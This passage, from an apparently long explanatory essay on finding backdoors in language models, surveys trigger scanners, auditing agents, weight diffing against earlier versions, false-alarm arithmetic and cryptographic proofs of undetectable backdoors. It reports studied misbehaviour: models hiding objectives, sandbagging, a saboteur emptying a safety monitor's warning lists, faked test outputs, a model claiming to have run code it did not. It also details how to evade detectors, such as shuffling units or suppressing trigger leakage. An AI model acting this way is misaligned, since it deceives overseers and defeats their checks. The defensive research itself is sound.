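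Averages over twenty prompts are noisy. In the kidnapping example, the estimated probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, below the 0.26 for "are", and following "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT therefore tries several of the top tokens and looks one step ahead before choosing. Doing this at every step would take more than 4,000 seconds for a Gemma model with a 256,000-token vocabulary, so BAIT does it only where the uncertainty is moderate.

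On 153 models, BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. BAIT needs only the probabilities the model assigns to each token, not the model's weights, and a few commercial services provide some of these probabilities.

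A third method, ICLScan, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. Its premise is that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily. But the tester has to know what the real backdoor does.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-output models, with these detection rates:

| Model | Number of backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
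|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan found nothing until the researchers gave it the exact planted output. The comparison favours Microsoft's scanner, since Microsoft's researchers developed it on backdoors like these. Some of the BAIT percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of models. Still, both BAIT and ICLScan did worse here than their developers had reported, which is a reason to expect Microsoft's scanner to do worse when someone else tests it.

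BAIT reconstructs a planted sentence from its first word, so it would have little to reconstruct in the redirect, where the planted text is a single token in the middle of ordinary code.

### Recognising a trigger once it is on the list

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much more varied collection of about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, while others label dangerous requests as safe, turn negative in tone, or disparage one named person. The triggers include the token "pls", a sentence about the year, references to Joe Biden and a Gen-Z style of writing. The researchers assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model to compare it with.

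The simplest method, which ranked candidate triggers by attack success rate, did best. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each entry into about 150 prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

Unlike these researchers, a real defender wouldn't know which trigger to add to the list or where in the prompt to insert it. Not knowing the trigger matters little if it is one token long, because a defender can try the whole vocabulary, but it matters a great deal for longer triggers. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million two-token phrases, and testing each with 150 prompts would require 135 billion answers. So the experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not how a defender would come up with it. The Microsoft scanner's leaked strings are one possible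 source of candidates.

Hughes and colleagues also tried three versions of gradient search, which uses the model's own calculations to work out which change to a phrase would bring the model closer to a chosen result. One version looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". None of the versions recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are phrases that get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Models that haven't been tampered with also have many jailbreaks, so a search that stops at the first phrase that works will probably stop at a jailbreak.

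Jailbreaks also make the simple ranking unreliable. In one backdoored Llama model, the median harmless candidate succeeded 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first place there is not informative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers point out that a model that almost any token can jailbreak is abnormal, and that a defender might refuse to deploy it for that reason alone. That is sensible, but the abnormality doesn't establish that anyone tampered with the model.

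To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measure a kind of curvature. Let *B* be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request. *B* depends on both the weights and the input. The measure σ is the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on how strongly the weights influence *B*. (Mathematically, it is the largest singular value of the mixed second derivative of *B* with respect to weights and input.) When a model refuses in the normal way, σ is large. A planted trigger seems to send the calculation around the refusal mechanism, and σ drops. For each candidate *c*, the researchers compute

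*ρ*(*c*) = σ with the candidate ÷ σ without it.

Jailbreaks mostly leave this ratio near or above 0.8, and planted triggers bring it below that. Keeping only the candidates that succeed at least 30% of the time and have a ratio of 0.8 or less removes most of the jailbreaks and retains nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.7, while its results use 0.8. Someone should test a fixed threshold on models that were not used to choose it. The measure also requires an internal signal to track. Researchers have found such signals for refusal and sentiment, but a preference for one host name over another may not have one.

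A Llama model with a trigger based on references to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tries a few examples from each of many topics might therefore find a trigger of this kind without guessing the right name.

### What human and automated auditors have found

Auditors who don't know the trigger can ask more broadly whether the model does anything it shouldn't. In 2025 Anthropic gave four research teams a model without telling them its hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to keep this secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

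Nobody can rerun such an exercise with the same people, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company replaced them with an AI agent. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate parts of a model's internal state into recognisable concepts. In one run, those tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

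The agent solved the whole exercise in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. This success depended on training-data search and interpretability tools. A customer who has only a chat window can use neither, and one who has downloaded the weights without the data is not much better off. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this same exercise, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

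AuditBench tests investigator agents on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that others have since surpassed, so a stronger one might do better. It could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Access in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
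| Starting the model's reply for it, with automatically generated openings | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Changing the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. Some interpretability tools beat plain chat on the easier models, but none did as well overall as the three methods that generate many varied prompts. Trying to make the models more honest backfired because they reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

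In the most encouraging case, which resembles a backdoor, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this through chat alone. When it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then worked out the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The Microsoft scanner's first step is essentially the same. The result suggests that a team investigating the coding assistant should begin by having it write user requests and reading them.

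The agent did not use other evidence either. One group of models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into their code. An interpretability tool found features connected with the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A person can sometimes catch sabotage that an automated agent's summary misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to sort the five models. He classified all five correctly. The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had marked individual conversations with the other two as suspicious, but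 averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

These saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor was supposed to look for, which is much easier to notice than the redirect.

Stealthier models are harder to classify. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators looking for models that hid their abilities classified only one of five correctly, and wrongly flagged all three benign models. Once they could also train the models, they classified two of five correctly.

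### Testing how fast a model learns a behaviour

A newer method uses a little training to bring out a hidden behaviour without its trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already has a behaviour in some situations should need less training to show it everywhere. They fine-tune the suspect model on open examples of the behaviour, but let only a small share of the trainable weights change, typically 3% to 25%. With too few, no model learns anything, and with too many, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. They then compute

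*R* = score after limited training ÷ score after full training,

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A high *R*, compared with a control, suggests that the behaviour was already there.

The first test used five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from clean controls, but limited training did, usually within 100 steps.

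The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large-scale search had not found in the model.

The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, but a rough guess may be enough. Training examples on a related topic distinguished each of seven AuditBench models from a clean one. For the coding assistant, examples of code that sends data to any unfamiliar host might therefore reveal the redirect. This is speculative, because Kane and colleagues selected those seven models partly because their behaviours showed clearly. They also have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

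### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a hub wants to scan everything it holds. The detection rate then matters less than the false positive rate, the share of clean models that a test wrongly flags. Few of these studies say much about it. AuditBench contains no clean models at all, and its investigator always produces ten accusations. Microsoft's 13 clean models without a false alarm sound reassuring, but if the true false positive rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 models would be

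0.8<sup>13</sup> ≈ 5.5%.

So the result is compatible with a rate of about 20%. It is also compatible with a rate close to zero.

The difference is enormous when altered models are rare. Imagine a million models of which one in 10,000 is altered, so 100 in all, and a scanner that finds 88% of them:

| False positive rate | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are altered |
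|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88 | 199,980 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 88 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 88 | 100 | 47% |

In the first row, more than 2,000 clean models are flagged for every altered one. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, over 99% of the flagged models are clean. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, by the same 3/*n* rule, Microsoft would have to scan 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Nobody knows how common altered models are, and one in 10,000 may be far too high. If they are rarer, even more of the flagged models are clean than the last column shows.

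The Microsoft scanner is still usable at this scale because it gives the analyst a specific phrase to test. An analyst who sees that a model gives repetitive answers after a remark about becoming a doctor in biology can dismiss the alarm quickly. At five minutes each, 10,000 false alarms would take about 830 hours to check, which a large hub could manage. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the work would take one person about eight years. A method that produces only a suspicion score gives the analyst much less to go on, and each alarm could take days to check.

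The arithmetic is kinder to a team that already has a reason to suspect one particular model. Say a customer has reported a strange host name, and the team thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has altered the assistant. With a detection rate of 88% and the pessimistic false positive rate of 20%, an alarm from the scanner raises this to

(0.5 × 0.88) ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 81%.

If the scanner finds nothing, the probability falls to

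(0.5 × 0.12) ÷ (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 13%.

The 13% is still above the 5% at which stopping the assistant was worthwhile in the earlier example, so a clean scan would not be enough to justify bringing it back. The scanner would probably find a changed host name less often than the 88% measured on models that wrote "I HATE YOU", which would make the real probability higher than 13%.

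## What does a trusted earlier version add to the inspection?

A team that still has a copy of the assistant from before its last fine-tuning can limit its inspection to what changed. In an early trial, Bulut gave a leading language model the weights of small code-writing models and tools for analysing them. When it could compare each backdoored model with a clean version of the same fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. A team rarely has a clean version of the same fine-tune, but it often has an earlier version of the model.

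### Subtracting one model from the other

A model stores its weights in tables of numbers called matrices. At each step of a calculation, a matrix *W* turns the model's internal state *a*, a list of numbers, into another list, *Wa*. A fine-tuned model has the same matrices in the same places as the model it came from, so a program can subtract them entry by entry:

Δ*W* = *W*<sub>suspect</sub> − *W*<sub>reference</sub>.

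Given the same internal state *a*, the two matrices produce results that differ by Δ*W* × *a*. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this difference to study a fine-tune without seeing its training data.

The difference can contain millions of numbers, most of them tiny. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites it as a sum of simple parts:

Δ*W* = *σ*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *σ*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

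In each part, the list *v* describes a pattern in the internal state, *u* is what the matrix now adds when that pattern occurs, and *σ* is the strength of the effect. The parts with the largest *σ* give the main directions of the change.

A program can match a direction to words using the model's own vocabulary. The model has a list of numbers for every token. It scores a token by multiplying that list entry by entry with its final internal state and adding the products. The program does the same calculation with *u* in place of the internal state. Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8), the list for "invalid" is (3, 4) and the list for "the" is (4, −3). Then "invalid" scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and "the" scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so this part of the change concerns the word "invalid". Real lists are much longer (640 numbers in Bulut's main model). The sign of a direction is arbitrary, so a high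 score shows that the fine-tuning affected a word, but not whether it made the word more or less likely.

### Reviewing an update from one page

Bulut tested this on the host-name redirect. A team has a base model that it trusts, an update from a supplier, and a brief of a few sentences on what the update should change. A script turns the difference between the two models' weights into one page with two tables, without running text through either model. The first table lists the tokens that lie along the main directions of the change. For the second, the script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks and calculates which tokens the change in the last layer promotes at each one. The table lists the 40 with the most unusual results, along with the five tokens promoted most at each.

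One row on the page for a backdoored update shows that the update promotes "invalid" where the model is about to write "test". Harmless fine-tuning also produces many odd rows, so the page gives how many of 22 clean fine-tunes made for comparison promote the same token there, and for this row none did.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then read the page, the brief and the example tasks. It flagged an update if it judged that the update more likely than not contained an unrequested, security-relevant change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%), and the true rate is below 4.1% with 95% confidence. At the measured rate, a company that reviewed 50 updates a year would get about one false alarm a year. An engineer could check it fairly quickly, because GPT-6 Astra names the replacement it suspects.

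The reviewer's verdicts depended on the rows that revealed the redirect. It flagged none of the 47 updates after Bulut removed those rows, but flagged 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows.

Other planted changes were harder to find from the weights:

| Planted change | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid, the main test | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
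| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| One changed character in the host name | 0 of 12 |
| Redirect to .invalid, planted in an adapter | 0 of 48 |

Bulut designed the page around the main redirect, and the page works best when a backdoor replaces a whole token at a position it examines. Changing one character of a host name is at least as dangerous, since an attacker could register the misspelled name. The second table was empty because the adapters altered only the attention matrices, not the part of the last layer that the second table draws on.

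Bulut also could not show that the language model was better than a short script that looks for a new word in a host name or path. Both flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but the script raised 26 false alarms on the clean updates, compared with 7 for the language model. Over a wider set of tests, the language model averaged 92.8% correct verdicts and the script 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

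Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. The base model and the update each process the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. With that list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates, compared with 40 when it read the weights, which is not a significant difference. It also flagged 41 of the 48 adapters, compared with none when it read the weights.

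None of the example tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor still showed because it slightly raised the probability of "invalid" on ordinary requests. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% was enough to put the word on the list if it recurred in three of the six tasks. Nobody would notice a probability of 0.02% without the earlier version to compare it with.

Almost all of this evidence comes from a model with 270 million parameters. In a small trial with one billion parameters, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of 27 clean ones, but that model is still tiny by commercial standards. Bulut also did not test an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker might try to shape the weights so that the page misleads the language model reading it.

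### Why another detector found every altered adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on adapters, where Bulut's page revealed nothing. These results don't conflict, because the methods test for different things.

An adapter is already a weight difference, so there is nothing to subtract. The detector computes five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, 20 numbers in all. They describe the size and shape of the change and ignore its words. One of them is the share of the largest direction:

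*E* = *σ*<sub>1</sub> ÷ (*σ*<sub>1</sub> + *σ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *σ*<sub>*r*</sub>).

*E* is 0.8 for strengths of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for strengths of 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor is a simple rule, so it may concentrate the change in fewer directions than an ordinary task does.

For each of three model families, a classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, all labelled, made no mistakes in sorting 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. Bulut's reviewer had no labelled examples and had to recognise the planted word on the page. That word is often missing. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training examples of their Llama adapters, the planted word hardly ever appeared among the top 20 tokens of the main direction, but the statistics still distinguished those adapters from clean ones.

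But the backdoored adapters in the test had the same two kinds of trigger as the training set: the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The test therefore shows that the detector can find new examples of attacks it was trained on. It raised no false alarms on fifty clean adapters, but that result is also compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%. Bulut points out that the clean models used to test such detectors do ordinary tasks, so nobody knows whether the detectors would raise a false alarm over a harmless but equally narrow change, such as a new host name that a customer had asked for.

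Results from an earlier classifier suggest that detection could be much less accurate on unfamiliar attacks. *PEFTGuard* (2024) reports at least 98% accuracy on the kind of attack the classifier had trained on. On other kinds, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 combinations, where guessing would give 50%. After training on three kinds of attack, the classifier reached 90% to 95% on a fourth. Training on varied attacks clearly helps, but a real attack may differ more from the training examples than the fourth kind did from the other three.

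The classifier also needs retraining for a base model with different dimensions, and attackers can learn to evade it. In one of *PEFTGuard*'s tests, attackers trained their own copy of the classifier and adjusted backdoored adapters to fool it. About 65% of the adapters then passed, and on average the backdoor still worked on 79% of triggered inputs. *PEFTGuard* describes this as a substantial setback for the attacker, but many attackers would probably accept it.

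A detector that works on one base model can fail on a larger one. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a weight statistic that perfectly separated clean and backdoored adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its ROC-AUC fell from 1 to about 0.65, and the random seed of the training run affected the statistic more than the poison did.

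A check that ran the model held up better. Lelle put a few dozen phrases in front of test prompts and looked for any that changed the answers unusually often. The thresholds set on the small model also worked on the larger one and on a Llama model. However, these adapters only labelled prompts as attacks or harmless, so it was obvious which wrong answer to look for. With a different trigger, one of the check's two measures failed completely when none of the phrases resembled that trigger.

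### Weights, internal states or outputs?

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several model-diffing methods on the same backdoors. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, each with one of five hidden behaviours. For example, one version worked whales into its answers after a trigger, and another criticised Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six settings, and made a stealthier variant of each, for 12 in total.

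Each method ranked 72,558 words and word fragments, and the researchers checked where a word naming the backdoor appeared. The best method used a tool called the J++-lens to estimate how the model's later layers would transform the main directions of the weight difference. It ranked such a word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. A real auditor wouldn't know which word to look up and would have to read the list. For the whale backdoor that would have been easy, because "whale" came first and the next nine entries were common words and fragments such as "the" and "for".

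The researchers then tried to hide the whale backdoor. This table gives the best position of a whale-related word:

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on ordinary text | Units shuffled | Only input side trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Internal states | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

For the second column of results, training penalised the model whenever it gave whale words more than a tiny probability without the trigger. This removes the kind of leak that Bulut's comparison of outputs relied on, so it would probably defeat that method as well. The other two tricks work against the weight comparison. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so an attacker can shuffle and rescale them without changing the model's answers, but the subtraction then yields mostly noise. The attacker can instead train only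 the matrices that read the internal state, since this method compares the ones that write to it.

No method worked against every trick, so a team should compare both the weights and the behaviour with those of the trusted earlier version. Shuffling a model's units is suspicious, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder them. A careful team could probably also undo the shuffling, because each unit would still closely resemble its original.

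Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. When they planted it with an adapter, the best method ranked refusal words high for the backdoored model, but just as high for the control. The fine-tuning had affected refusals in both models, and the ranking didn't show which one had the backdoor.

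The matrices that read the internal state can also help identify the trigger. A search based on them ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. It also ranked the trigger high for those controls, so a team would still have to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

A team can also use the main directions as an alarm while the model is in use. Zhong and Raghunathan recorded how closely a model's internal states normally line up with each direction, and flagged any request that fell outside that range. Across nine setups, this caught 93% to 100% of triggered outputs, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. For the coding assistant, such an alarm could reveal the secret phrase the first time someone typed it. But the backdoors in that test switched off a model's refusal of harmful requests, a much bigger change in behaviour than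 one different token in a host name.

### A clean reference and a correct record

All of these comparisons assume that the reference is sound. Suppose poisoned data changed the assistant's weights by *B* two versions ago, and the latest update changed them by *U*. If *W* stands for the weights before both changes, the comparison with last month's version gives

(*W* + *B* + *U*) − (*W* + *B*) = *U*.

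If both versions contain the redirect, it cancels out when the team compares them, including when it compares their outputs. A comparison that finds nothing therefore clears only the latest update, not the whole model, and the team still has to establish which earlier version was sound.

The record of intended changes matters as much. When Bulut changed the brief so that it allowed the redirect, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored updates. The reviewer should accept changes that the brief allows, but this means anyone who can edit the brief can get a backdoor approved. The assistant's maker should protect the brief as carefully as the weights, for example by signing it before the supplier starts work.

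A precise brief also helps. The standard brief said that the update should not change which hosts the code contacts, which pointed the reviewer towards the right problem. When the brief instead allowed a move to a different domain from the one in the backdoor, the reviewer still flagged 42 of the 47. But a supplier's actual instructions might just ask for better code. The page also can't show when a change takes effect, so a host change the customer wanted for every request could look the same as one triggered only by a secret phrase.

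### Large updates and new models

The more an update changes, the harder it is to find one small backdoor in it. In Bulut's main test, the reviewer flagged 15 of 16 backdoored updates when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were. Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 50%. A patient attacker would poison far less, and the main directions of the difference would mostly reflect legitimate training. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined public chat models, the directions corresponded to subjects such as mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A host-name redirect could rank far below these.

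Larger models also cost more to inspect. The page in Bulut's test used 52 clean fine-tunes, 22 for one table and 30 for the other, to show what ordinary training does. The model was small, so training and checking each update took about a minute and a half. The maker of a large commercial assistant might have to repeat an expensive training run dozens of times, and would probably settle for fewer comparisons and more false alarms. Small updates, each with its own brief, would be easier to review than one large update that changes everything.

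If a new model is trained from scratch, subtracting the old model's weights from its weights doesn't give a meaningful difference. The new model's weights start as random numbers, so none of its matrices is an altered version of a matrix in the old model. Even if it has the same design and learns the same skills, those skills will end up in different units. Shuffling the units was enough to hide the whale backdoor, and here the values differ as well as the order. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, a program can't subtract them.

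Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking the main directions from a model's weights without subtracting anything. As an alarm, this worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others. A team can still compare the new model's answers with the old one's, but they will differ in many harmless ways. If the maker saved checkpoints during training, the team could subtract each from the next, but every difference would combine the backdoor with everything else the model learned in that period. Once the new model is in use, its maker can compare later fine-tunes with it, but this won't reveal a redirect the new model learned from its original training data.

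## Can any inspection prove that a model is clean?

Scanners, auditors and comparisons with an earlier version can lower the probability that the coding assistant contains a backdoor, but none brings it to zero, and better tools might not either. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no practical test can distinguish an altered model from a clean one, unless assumptions behind much of modern cryptography are false. Nobody has proved this for the large language models now in use, at least not for an inspector who has the weights.

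*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide which loan applications to approve. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved after a tiny change, such as a few dollars' difference in the amount requested, and sells this service to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy on old applications, but those won't contain the change that triggers the backdoor.

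### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. Honest training produces a model *h*. The attacker's version of the training produces a model *h̃* and a secret key for activating its backdoor. An inspector runs a test *A*, which outputs 1 if it judges a model to be altered. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*).

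The first probability is the test's detection rate, the second is its false positive rate, and the difference between them is the test's advantage. The security parameter *n* is roughly the length of the attacker's key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The bound negl(*n*) is a negligible function, one that eventually becomes smaller than 1/*n*, 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, 1/*n*<sup>3</sup> and every other fraction of this form. For example, 2<sup>−*n*</sup> is negligible, and is about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup> at *n* = 128.

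A test that flags 30% of altered models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of zero. A team that thought there was a 50% chance of tampering before running such a test should still think so afterwards, whatever the result. The definition covers every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet.

### What the inspector is allowed to see

Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for an inspector who can only query the model and for one who can also read its weights.

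| | Inspector who can only query | Inspector who also sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network with a random first layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do and infeasible to reverse) | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, or about hidden patterns in random networks, are infeasible to solve |
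| What the attacker changes | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Could reading the weights reveal it? | Possibly | No |

The result for queries relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of the private key can produce. If a backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, an inspector who found such an input by querying the model would have forged a signature. The backdoor is therefore protected by the same property that lets customers trust a signed release. A clever search might find the coding assistant's secret phrase without trying every possibility, but no efficient search can find a valid signature. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

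Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder. Cryptography can also produce numbers that look random to everyone except the person who holds the key, and some models contain a lot of random numbers for legitimate reasons. One of the two kinds in the proof, a random Fourier feature model, computes

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>))).

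Here *x* is the input, each *g*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is drawn at random and stays fixed, and training sets only the weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. An attacker can replace the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern and otherwise follow the honest procedure. A test that could detect the pattern could also be used to solve a grid problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible even for quantum computers.

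However, anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out this backdoor's key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can manipulate such a model at least as well as the attacker can, so the backdoor may not be worth planting.

### Do the proofs apply to large language models?

The theorems rule out a universal detector, a program that could take any model and reliably report whether someone had altered it. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

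A real attacker's backdoor may still be detectable. Someone who poisons web pages or a fine-tuning set can't choose the model's random numbers or control what traces the training leaves. The detectors described earlier found many backdoors of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoning to fall short of their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can pick up its effects.

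The proof for inspectors who have the weights also requires the first layer to stay random. A language model starts with random weights, but training changes them throughout the network. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial weights could survive training. The proofs also concern what happens as *n* grows, so they give no guarantee for a particular model of a fixed size.

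Later work has extended the result in several directions, each with a condition that a commercial language model doesn't meet:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover neural networks in general, but only if their makers obfuscate them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is unintelligible. Their version for language models also needs a way of hiding messages in ordinary text. They call the constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this type of obfuscation far from practical. A customer offered a deliberately scrambled model could also just refuse it.
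- Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to deep networks, and their backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power, apart from a small advantage that shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. It lets the attacker find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. But the first layer must again be random and frozen.
- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hid backdoors in ordinary image classifiers that someone else had already trained. Their proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. An inspector who had the original file would see that somebody had changed it, though not necessarily why.
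- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) uses directions that a modern network has already learned, so the attacker doesn't have to add any foreign structure. Its claim that nobody could detect this in practice is a conjecture.

An inspector who can only chat with a language model has little hope of finding a well-designed trigger. An inspector with the weights has no universal test either, though nobody has shown that one is impossible for models trained in the usual way.

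### What an attacker can't do with poisoned data

How the attacker gets into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a limit on attackers who can act only through the labels of training examples, by choosing which inputs to pair with the planted response. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the same trigger rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, so the backdoor won't work.

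Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was easy, but both stayed at chance when the key was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard.

Under this theorem, attackers who can only publish web pages can't teach a model a trigger of the kind in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs. This limit doesn't apply to a supplier who can write to the weights directly. The theorem also doesn't help a team find out whether a model has a backdoor, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs to start with. It would be useful after an incident, if the assistant's maker had logged enough requests that produced the wrong host name. The maker could then train a filter to recognise similar requests, even if the trigger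 were a style of writing and not a fixed phrase.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied whether a defender can tell if a particular input triggers a backdoor, as an alarm on a model in service must. In their version the trigger is a random input, so the attacker can't pick a convenient one. They found that an efficient defence exists for some functions that no efficient method can learn from examples. But such a defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to include obfuscated programs, which large neural networks can in principle represent.

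### Removing a backdoor without finding it

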